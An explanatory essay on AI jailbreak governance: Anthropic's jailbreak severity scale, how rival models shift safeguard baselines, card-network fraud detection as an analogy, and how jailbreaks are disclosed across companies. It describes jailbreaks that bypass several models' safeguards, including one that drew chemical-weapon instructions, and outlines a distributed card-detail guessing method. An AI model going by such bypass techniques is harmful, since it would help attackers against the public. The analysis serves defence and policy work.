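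Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, gives the best argument for the government's comparison. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the zoo should worry about the cage. Mowshowitz generally accepts this reasoning in AI safety but thinks nothing went wrong with Fable, because fixing code was something it was supposed to do.

Mowshowitz also proposes an experiment that could settle the dispute. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know the flaw's location would try to exploit it with Fable, using Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable did no better, the bypass would have given attackers nothing new.

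Anthropic's published comparison can't replace this experiment, because it used flaws that weaker models could find. The US official said the government also ran tests, but Axios reports no results. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Dozens of security experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their experience with other models is useful evidence, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report. Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. Whether the same technique would have worked on harder problems is less clear.

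### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only cybersecurity. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
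| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | One software vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

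The sum of the scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness.

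If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, even if it's public, easy to use and effective for many kinds of attack. Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in ordinary tutorials is rated CJS-0.

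Anthropic uses a hypothetical example involving Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Log4Shell is a flaw in free software that a huge number of programs use to keep logs, and it became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If someone used the same jailbreak to get the same answer today, the capability gain would be zero, because Log4Shell is famous and every security scanner detects it. The scoring would stop there with a rating of CJS-0, even though the model had done the same thing in both cases.

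This seems right for Log4Shell. Since 2021, attackers have gained other ways to find the flaw, but people are safer only because defenders now know about it and can fix it. Suppose instead that a careless company releases a model that can find hundreds of unknown flaws. The release makes the world more dangerous, and this lowers the rating of a jailbreak that lets a better protected model find the same flaws. The jailbreak now has a capability gain of zero, even if nobody has fixed any of them.

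The comparison also affects what Fable's classifiers allow. Anthropic classes a search for flaws as high-risk, and tries to block it, when other widely available models can't easily find those flaws. When other models can already find them, it classes the search as low-risk and expects to allow more of this work. A rival's release can therefore move a task from high-risk to low-risk without any change in Fable.

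The security newsletter Resilient Cyber raises two further objections in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). First, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's computers than in a customer service chatbot, but none of the four axes measures this. Second, people may not trust a scale that belongs to the companies whose models it rates. The second problem seems worst for capability gain, since a company can lower the rating of a jailbreak of its own model by finding a rival's model that does the same thing.

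### Why the comparison is useful

A safeguard prevents harm only if attackers do less damage when it is in place. In the earlier example with three deployments, strengthening Small's protection further achieved nothing once Medium was easier to break. Anthropic would likewise have achieved nothing if it had spent a month keeping Fable from finding flaws that anyone could find with GPT-5.5.

It would also have hurt defenders. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a flaw, it's better to let Fable find and fix it too. Otherwise attackers use another model while Fable's customers, many of whom are trying to secure their own software, go without its help. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the new classifier hurts defenders by sending ordinary debugging work to a weaker model.

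Moussouris adds that attackers kept working with GPT-5.5 and other models while Fable was unavailable. This is plausible, but Moussouris gives no figures, and it doesn't show how many attackers would have preferred Fable. A comparison with another model is most convincing when that model is as easy to get, as good at the task and no more likely to get the attacker caught. A rival's model that attackers first have to jailbreak should count for less than one that answers without a jailbreak.

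### When every company makes the same comparison

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and each model's safeguard costs $50 to break. If only one company improved its safeguard so that breaking it cost $5,000, attackers would use the other company's model and still pay $50. Each company is therefore right that improving its safeguard alone would achieve nothing. But if both improved their safeguards, attackers would have to pay $5,000, so when neither does, the public misses a hundredfold increase in protection.

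When judging a safeguard by what other models already offer, it is a mistake to treat other companies' behaviour as fixed. When Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5, OpenAI could have pointed to Opus 4.8, and both could have pointed to Kimi. The comparison may be sensible for a company deciding what to do next week, but a government that can set rules for several companies should ask what would happen if they all changed together.

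Small gains can also add up. If each new model makes attackers 10 percent more effective than the previous one did, then after ten releases they are about 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59), even if everyone considered each gain too small to worry about. OpenAI found that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could do, but that finding covers a single release and doesn't show how much a series of such releases could add.

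One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline as well as a moving one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, starts from the risk in a world without AI assistance. Against that baseline, risk after the tenth release in the example would be up 159 percent. A company can't tell from this figure whether its own safeguard is worthwhile, because the figure includes the effect of everyone else's releases. But it shows whether overall risk is rising, which a series of comparisons with the latest rival can hide.

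The moving baseline also gives careless companies influence over careful ones. A company that releases a capable model with weak safeguards increases misuse directly. It also makes jailbreaks of similar models look less serious, so other companies have less reason to fix them. If those companies relax their own safeguards as a result, the next company to make the comparison will have more weakly protected models to point to.

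This can happen even if everyone is honest, and it is hard to check whether they are. "Widely available" could mean a model that anyone can download, one that requires a paid account, or one that gives the answer only after a jailbreak. A company that wants a low rating will prefer the broadest definition.

### What the companies' safety frameworks allow

Large developers publish frameworks that describe which model abilities they consider dangerous and what protection those require. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all made some allowance for what other companies or existing tools could do.

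| Developer and version | How other models could affect its safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could reduce them if a rival released a model with the same dangerous abilities and weaker protection | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay better protected than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might reduce them if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level without equivalent protection | Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
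| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones | None as specific as OpenAI's |
| Meta, February 2025 | It counted an outcome as catastrophic only if existing tools could not already bring it about in the same way | The comparison was part of the definition, so no separate decision was necessary |

Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its version with one that separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

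OpenAI's conditions were the most demanding. If two companies each promised to stay better protected than the other, neither could use the other to justify weakening its safeguards. But a third company that had made no such promise could release a model with hardly any safeguards, and both could then weaken theirs to just above that level. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this. It's also the hardest to check, because any one company's contribution will look small once a similar model is available without protection.

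Meta's approach had a different weakness. A rival's release could change what counted as catastrophic without anyone at Meta deciding to lower its standards, whereas OpenAI had to make such a decision and tell the public about it.

### Abilities that other models don't have

The comparison with other models can also be a reason for stronger safeguards. When only the best model can do a task, as with Large in the earlier example, only that model's safeguards matter for that task.

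Shortly before the suspension, Anthropic reported that its Mythos-class model could turn newly published software fixes into working attacks within hours, and sometimes minutes, instead of weeks. Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, said one person without specialised skills could process a month's worth of fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. We can't infer anything about an ability like this from the fact that a model as weak as Haiku could reproduce one of Amazon's results.

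So a developer has to make the comparison separately for each task. Fable's safeguards could add almost no protection for simple flaws and a great deal for complicated ones. The government's claim that Mythos was in a class of its own and the experts' claim that it wasn't uniquely good may each be true of some tasks. A single statement about whether "other models can do this" is too crude for deciding whether to suspend a whole model or leave it alone.

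### How much time a safeguard gains

This advantage doesn't last, since weakly protected models eventually catch up. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos "within months", which is in line with the estimates of the open-weight lag. Until then, a safeguard delays attackers by roughly

time gained = the shorter of J and L

where J is the time until attackers find a practical way around the safeguard, and L is the time until they can get the same ability from a weakly protected model.

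If J is two months and L is six, the safeguard gains two months. Improving the safeguard until J is twelve months gains only four more, because attackers can use a different model after six. If a careless company releases an equally capable model after three months, the gain falls to three, however good the safeguard is. The formula treats all attackers alike, but in practice some will find a jailbreak early and others will never look for one.

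The value of this time depends on how defenders use it. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, it gave access to 12 American companies, and later to about 40 more, so that they could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. Six months may be plenty of time to fix a known flaw, but it's very little time to develop a vaccine.

The suspension shortened the defenders' head start without affecting attackers who used other models. Lutnick's order covered Mythos as well as Fable, so the companies that were supposed to be getting the head start lost access too. Some American organisations got it back on 26 June, after two weeks. If other developers were six months behind, those two weeks were about 8 percent of the head start, and organisations that waited longer lost more.

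A safeguard that slows defenders as much as attackers gains very little. Anthropic therefore gives approved defenders a less restricted model, Mythos, while everyone else uses Fable. Moussouris objects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and a small hospital may need help with its software more than a large bank does. The approach works best if the approved companies fix software that many others use, since the hospital can then install the fix without access to the model.

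Delaying misuse by a few months can also matter more than it seems, because a developer that stays ahead and keeps its safeguards strong can do so for each new ability. By the time weakly protected models can do what Fable could do in June 2026, the best models will have new abilities that nobody else offers. If the developer weakens its safeguards because its older abilities are already available elsewhere, it may give attackers the newer ones as well.

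## How card networks deal with weakly protected merchants

No AI company can stop a rival from releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. Visa and Mastercard have a similar problem with careless shops, but they have far more power over those shops than an AI company has over its rivals. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes the payment system as "only as strong as its weakest participant". But the networks don't have to wait for every shop to become careful, because they can look for fraud across all the shops at once and penalise the worst ones.

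### How a card payment works

When someone buys shoes online, the shop (the merchant) needs approval from the bank that issued the card. The answer usually comes within two seconds, although the request passes through several companies that each see a different part of the traffic.

| Who | What they do | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Types in the card details | Their own payments |
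| Merchant | Decides which details to ask for and sends the request | Attempts in its own shop |
| Merchant's bank, often through a company called a payment gateway | Passes the request to the network and later receives the money | Attempts at all the merchants it serves |
| Card network | Carries the request to the issuer and the answer back | Attempts on the same card at different merchants |
| Card issuer | Approves or declines the payment and later pays | Its customers' balances, addresses and spending habits |

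Visa handles roughly a billion payments a day, according to Reuters' *Visa Joins Growing Alarm Over AI-Powered Risks* (2026).

An online merchant can't check that the customer is holding the card, so it asks for details that only the cardholder should know, such as the expiry date, the three-digit security code on the back and sometimes the address. Merchants choose which of these to ask for, and many keep the list short because every extra step puts off some customers. Criminals exploit this through card testing, which Visa calls enumeration. They use software to guess card details and attempt payments to see which guesses are right.

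### The Newcastle experiment

Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017), in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, examined 400 of the most visited commercial websites and got usable results from 389. Of these, 26 asked only for the card number and expiry date, 291 also asked for the security code, and 25 asked for the security code and part of the address. The other 47 used 3D Secure, a system in which the card issuer checks the buyer, for example by asking for a password.

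All but six of the 342 sites without 3D Secure limited the number of wrong attempts, most of them to between six and ten. But each limit applied to a single site, so a criminal who reached it could carry on guessing somewhere else. The differences between the sites made this much easier, because the criminal could work out one detail at a time. An expiry date has at most 60 likely values, since most cards are valid for up to five years, and a security code has 1,000. The largest number of attempts needed is therefore

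one detail at a time: 60 + 1,000 = 1,060

both details at once: 60 × 1,000 = 60,000

If every site allowed ten attempts, the criminal would need 106 sites in the first case and 6,000 in the second. Ali and colleagues call the second attack close to impractical.

The researchers tried the attack on their own cards and found the expiry date and security code of all seven Visa cards among them. They made more than 11,000 guesses at security codes without hitting a central limit. To test whether a criminal could turn the details into cash, they sent money to a contact in India, who collected it 27 minutes after they began setting up the transfer.

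Mastercard's network detected the attack after fewer than ten attempts, even when the attempts were spread across different websites. Ten guesses at a security code have only a 1 percent chance of success, however many weakly protected merchants the criminal can use.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than the rest of the study, because Ali and colleagues don't report how many Mastercards they tested. A reader commenting on Finextra's *Guesswork alone can crack Visa card security* suspected that one bank simply had better fraud detection than another. Ali and colleagues maintain that the attack worked on Visa cards whichever bank had issued them, but seven cards are too few to confirm this.

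Visa replied that the research ignored the payment system's many layers of fraud prevention. It told Finextra that it gives issuers the data to judge how risky a payment is, and that merchants and issuers can take their own steps against guessing. *How to Guess Visa Card Details in Just 6 Seconds* (Roberts, 2016) noted that Visa did not say whether it would adopt a system like Mastercard's. The transfer to India is fairly good evidence against Visa's objection, since that payment got past whatever other layers there were.

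It is less clear how much criminals used the method. Newcastle University's *Six seconds to hack a credit card* (2016) linked it to a recent attack on Tesco Bank, whose customers lost £2.5 million. But Ali said in Threatpost's *Distributed Guessing Attack Reels in Payment Card Data* that there wasn't enough evidence of a link.

### Why careful shops couldn't solve the problem

Ali and colleagues warned 36 of the largest affected sites. Four weeks later, 28 had changed nothing. Six had slowed down or limited repeated attempts, which helped little as long as criminals could guess on other sites. The other two had started asking for an address, a check that looked sensible for one shop but could weaken the whole system because it gave criminals another place to guess addresses.

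A shop could protect itself with 3D Secure, but the extra login drove away up to 43 percent of customers in the United States and 55 percent in China, according to figures cited by Ali and colleagues. A careful shop would therefore lose sales to careless ones, and criminals could still work out its customers' card details on other sites. Two AI companies with equally weak safeguards are in much the same position, because the one that strengthens its safeguards could lose customers to the other without preventing the misuse.

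The study proposes two remedies. The first is for every merchant to ask for the same details. Criminals would then have to guess them all at once, which would raise the number of attempts from 1,060 to 60,000. The second is for a network or gateway to detect guessing by looking at all the attempts on a card together.

Central detection is much easier to introduce than uniform checks because it doesn't require merchants to change anything. Uniform checks only work if nearly all merchants adopt them, including those that would lose customers. But central detection needs a company that can see all the attempts. A gateway can monitor only its own merchants, so a criminal can get around its limits by moving to a shop that uses a different gateway. Ali and colleagues therefore thought the card network was the most obvious place for the defence, though they didn't know whether Visa could adapt its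 systems.

### What the networks do now

In 2019, Visa introduced a tool that searches online payments across its network for signs of card testing. In 2024, Visa added a score that estimates how likely an individual payment is to be a test, which the issuer can use to decide whether to approve the payment. According to Visa (2024), the model behind the score was trained on more than 15 billion transactions and takes about 20 milliseconds to score a payment. Visa claims that the score has an 85 percent lower rate of false alarms than other risk models.

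According to its *Biannual Threats Report* (2025), Visa also warns affected merchants and their banks, and helps them block the worst attacks after checking how many legitimate payments a block would stop. This is essentially the central detection that Ali and colleagues recommended.

Detection doesn't give a careless merchant any reason to improve, so Visa also has a monitoring programme, which Visa (2025) describes in a fact sheet. Every month, Visa works out this ratio for online and other remote payments:

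(fraud reports + disputed payments) / completed payments

In most of Visa's large markets, a merchant is over the limit if it has at least 1,500 reports and disputes in a month and they equal at least 1.5 percent of its payments. The threshold was 2.2 percent until Visa lowered it in April 2026. A shop with 100,000 payments and 1,600 reports and disputes a month, or 1.6 percent, would have been within the limit in March 2026 and over it in April.

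Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* lists a fee of $8 per report or dispute for such a merchant, which would come to $12,800 for that month. Visa starts charging after more than one breach in 12 months. Solidgate, another payment company, warns that Visa's sanctions can include closing the merchant's account.

The limits for merchants' banks are stricter. Visa classes a bank as "above standard" if the ratio for all its merchants together reaches 0.5 percent, and "excessive" at 0.7 percent. A bank that accepts too many bad merchants will reach these limits, so it has a reason to reject them or make them improve. If the banks do this, Visa doesn't have to supervise every shop itself.

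Visa has a separate limit for card testing, because a shop where criminals guess security codes may not suffer any fraud if they spend the money elsewhere. A merchant exceeds the limit if it has at least 300,000 tests and they make up at least 20 percent of its attempted payments. An attack spread thinly over many shops, like the one in the Newcastle study, would leave each shop far below that number, so Visa has to rely mainly on central detection for such attacks. Checkout.com lists the fee as $8 per fraud report or dispute, not per test, so a shop with many tests but little fraud of its own might pay very little.

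Three other rules reduce the harm that careless merchants can do:

- **A minimum standard.** The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every company that stores, processes or transmits card data. It forbids merchants to store security codes, for example. But Ali and colleagues point out that it doesn't make merchants ask for every card detail or use the optional filters against guessing. Merchants could follow the standard and still differ in the ways that made the Newcastle attack possible.
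- **A list of expelled merchants.** Mastercard runs a database called MATCH, in which banks record merchants they have dropped for reasons such as excessive fraud. Banks have to check it before they accept a new merchant, so an expelled shop can't easily start again at another bank.
- **Rules about who pays.** Cardholders generally don't have to pay for fraud with their card number. If a merchant doesn't use 3D Secure, it usually bears the loss itself, whereas a merchant that does can usually leave the loss with the issuer. This makes the extra login more attractive, though it doesn't make a shop pay for fraud elsewhere with details that criminals guessed on its site.

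### Whether the defences are working

According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses from card testing were 16 percent lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, although Visa blocked 13 percent more separate attacks. In its next report, announced in November, Visa (2026) said that the volume of card testing in the first half of 2026 was 35 percent higher than a year before, while losses from it were 21.4 percent lower. The loss per attempt fell by about 42 percent (0.786 / 1.35 ≈ 0.58).

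We would expect this if central detection were improving, but it could also happen if automation let criminals make many more attempts that had little chance of success. Visa is reporting on its own performance, and it sells some of the tools it praises. It also decides what counts as card testing and which losses to attribute to it, and its announcements give the recent changes only as percentages.

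In its spring report, Visa warns that "attackers are reallocating effort" to less protected targets, such as cardholders and the outside companies that serve merchants and banks. In a scam, the criminal persuades the cardholder to make the payment, so there are no card details to guess. Visa identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams in the second half of 2025. According to The New Statesman's *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), the figure for the first half of 2026 was more than $1.4 billion. Incidents at outside payment companies rose by 62 percent from one half-year to the next, and Visa linked these companies to 56 percent of the stolen card details it found.

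These numbers don't prove that better card security drove criminals to scams, because AI has also made scams cheaper to run and Visa may have become better at finding them. Still, a network that stops card testing at every shop at once can prevent criminals from switching shops, but not from switching to a different crime.

### What card networks have that AI companies lack

Visa's approach depends on a central point that every payment passes through, an identifier that stays the same, fairly quick confirmation of fraud, and the power to fine or expel. AI companies have some of these when dealing with wrappers but hardly any when dealing with one another.

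| Condition | Card network | Wrappers using one developer's model | Cloud platforms offering closed models | Rival developers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central point | The network | The developer | The cloud company, the developer or both, depending on the model | None | None; each host sees only its own customers |
| Lasting identifier | Card number | A code for each user, if the wrapper supplies one | The customer's account, which may cover many users | None in common | None on a private computer |
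| Quick confirmation of misuse | Cardholders' complaints and issuers' fraud reports | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare, and often no logs to check |
| Power to fine or expel | Fees, and expulsion through merchants' banks | Developer can block a user or cut off the wrapper | Cloud company can suspend customers; some developers can enforce their own rules too | None over one another | None once someone has downloaded the model |

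Checking payments at a central point is useful because a thief can't avoid it. Visa analyses every online card payment on its network, and someone who has stolen a Visa card number can't use it on Mastercard's network. But an attacker blocked by one AI developer can switch to another, unless the developers find a way to share what they see.

A card number also identifies the victim. The criminal can change computers, shops and false names, but every guess about a card includes its number, so Visa can notice the attack without knowing who is behind it. AI misuse usually has no such identifier, because a request for help with malware needn't mention the hospital the attacker plans to target. An AI company has to recognise the attacker instead, and attackers can open new accounts or use stolen ones.

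Fraud is also easier to confirm than AI misuse. Cardholders usually complain when they find an unknown payment on a statement, and Visa can then tell whether its score was right. This can take a while. According to Visa's description of the tool, 33 percent of the tested accounts that suffered fraud did so within five days, so about two thirds took longer. Visa's 2024 announcement gave the same figure as a share of all tested accounts. When Visa studied card details from two criminal marketplaces, it linked 85 to 93 percent of them to card testing at least 12 months earlier.

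Even a year's delay is better than never finding out, which can happen with AI misuse. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message seldom knows which model wrote it, and a company whose model answers a question about viruses may never learn what the user did with the answer. AI companies know immediately when a classifier blocks a request, much as Visa knows when an issuer declines a payment. But a block doesn't show whether the request was dangerous, and it gives no information about the harmful requests that got through.

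The threat of expulsion works because few online shops can do without Visa. Their customers choose which cards to carry, so a shop can't easily replace it. A developer can cut off a wrapper too, but the wrapper can switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one, and its customers may not notice. Developers can't cut off their rivals, so a minimum level of protection for the whole industry would need an agreement or a law.

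These conditions make joint defence possible but don't guarantee it. In 2016, Visa already had its network, card numbers and power over merchants, yet it did not notice the Newcastle researchers' guesses. Developers could make the same mistake with wrappers, for example by leaving user identifiers optional, as OpenAI does.

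## Sharing jailbreaks and fixes between companies

AI companies can tell one another how their safeguards failed, even without a central network like Visa's. A report about a jailbreak needn't identify anyone who used it, so it is easier to share than data on suspicious accounts. If it arrives in time, it also helps other companies defend against jailbreaks that transfer to their models. But organisations that receive such reports rarely pass them on, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

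### One jailbreak and eight services

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that mostly handles flaws in ordinary software, published a warning about two jailbreaks. David Kuzsmar had reported one that worked with almost the same wording on eight AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Jacob Liddle had reported another that worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC rated each as low in severity on its own, but saw a weakness common to many systems.

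The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists when it told each company.

| Company | Date of private warning | Days before publication | Reply on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
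| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | – | – |

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC then listed DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although it also named DeepSeek among the affected services. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but DeepSeek's is the only statement on record, so outsiders can't tell which companies fixed anything.

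The record stops at the developers, because CERT/CC lists no wrappers or hosts. This matters little for a wrapper, which gets the developer's fix automatically. But a host running an open-weight model from DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral keeps the old weights until it replaces them. It could add its own filter, but only if it knew about the jailbreak. Both hosts and attackers could read the public warning from 25 April.

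An attacker who needs only one of the services can use the jailbreak until the last of them has fixed it:

usable time = the largest value of dᵢ + fᵢ

where dᵢ is the time before company i hears of the jailbreak and fᵢ is the time it then needs for a fix. X heard 33 days after the first five companies. If every company had needed two weeks for a fix (an invented figure), those five would have been finished by 20 March, but attackers could have gone on using Grok until 22 April.

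### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that several large AI companies founded in 2023, tries to shorten the time before its members hear of a problem. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

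- **Flaws**, such as jailbreaks, other ways around safeguards, and tampering with training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, training safer models, planning for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring for misuse, and fixing flaws in a member's own systems. Without such limits, a company might hesitate to share its model's weaknesses, because a rival could use them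 to win sales.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking requests that could be harmless or dangerous. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

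Neither report discloses how many jailbreaks the Forum's members shared, which companies supplied them, or how many led to a fix. Both are the Forum's own accounts of its members' work. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but they were studying public reporting systems and could easily have missed a confidential exchange. The agreement may be working well, but outsiders can't check.

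The Forum's members don't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Forum therefore leaves out most wrappers and hosts, as well as the developer of Grok 4.5, the easiest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. It plans a trial with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. Joining wouldn't guarantee good protection, though, since Google DeepMind is a member and its Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second easiest to break.

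The Forum describes sharing as reciprocal and dependent on trust, which may make it harder to bring in weakly protected companies. In the *ContextualJailbreak* experiments, attacks transferred far better from a model with strong refusals to one with weak refusals than the reverse. If this holds more widely, a weakly protected company would learn a lot from a well-protected one's reports but have little to offer in return. The well-protected company might also reasonably worry about how well the other would keep those reports secret.

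### What happens to an outsider's report

Many jailbreaks come from independent researchers, who have to get a company's attention to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this is often impossible. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI, so the two know the reporting channels well but also have an interest in how companies deal with outside testers.

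They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, where they have them. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to it about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

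When Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it left out jailbreaks because it didn't think such a programme was the right way to handle them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google argued that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and asked people to report them through its products.

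This reasoning has some merit, since a company that pays for every jailbreak may end up buying many variations on one trick while the underlying weakness remains. But Google could accept detailed reports without paying for them. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons in Google's products, they could flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. They also argue that fixes need not take long, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

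Anthropic and OpenAI require researchers who do get into their reward programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applies its agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past its biology filters, and OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a similar jailbreak to $50,000 in July.

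Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company. Suppose a researcher sells Anthropic a jailbreak, then discovers it also works on Gemini and Grok. On a plain reading, the researcher needs Anthropic's permission to tell Google or SpaceXAI. Anthropic's terms let it share or publish whatever participants submit, so it could pass the jailbreak to Google through the Forum. But the Forum wouldn't reach SpaceXAI, and the researcher might never learn whether Anthropic had told Google.

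Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is sensible, because attackers could use a published jailbreak until the companies block it. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies straight away.

Anthropic already does much of this for hacking. After Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the hacking and biology rules to government pressure over Fable's hacking abilities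 rather than to the size of the risk. A stricter rule for biology may still be defensible, because software companies can use a published finding to fix their products, while a hospital can do much less with a finding about a virus.

Their remaining complaint is that companies grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor, and a researcher bound to secrecy can't ask outsiders to check the rating. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a common severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, with comments open until 21 December. The scale should make ratings easier to compare, but only if someone publishes them.

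Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies ignore reports for legal reasons, because a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue. This is plausible, though they don't show that it explains why any particular company didn't respond.

### Sending one report to everyone

CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Someone who finds a flaw tells CERT/CC, which identifies the affected companies and warns them privately. It gives them time to prepare a fix and then publishes an advisory, so no company can hide the flaw indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do the same for jailbreaks. It would also grade the jailbreaks, use developers' money to pay the people who find them, and publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

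The April 2025 warning shows that CERT/CC can already do part of this. It could reach seven companies, but because it depends on goodwill, it couldn't make them answer. Publishing repair times would put more pressure on the companies than a page on which nearly every entry reads "unknown".

FLARE-AI, which academic researchers released in July 2026, deals with an earlier step, reporting the flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI, users answer up to 30 questions, six of them required, to produce a standard machine-readable report. They then choose who receives it from a list of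 developers, public agencies and databases.

When it was released, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that sent reports to only a few organisations. One destination is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate fixes. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that experts there will review the reports and, where necessary, alert developers and the companies that build products on their models. Alerts could then reach wrappers and hosts, which the 2025 warning did not list. Somebody would have to track who runs which model, and no complete list exists for open-weight models.

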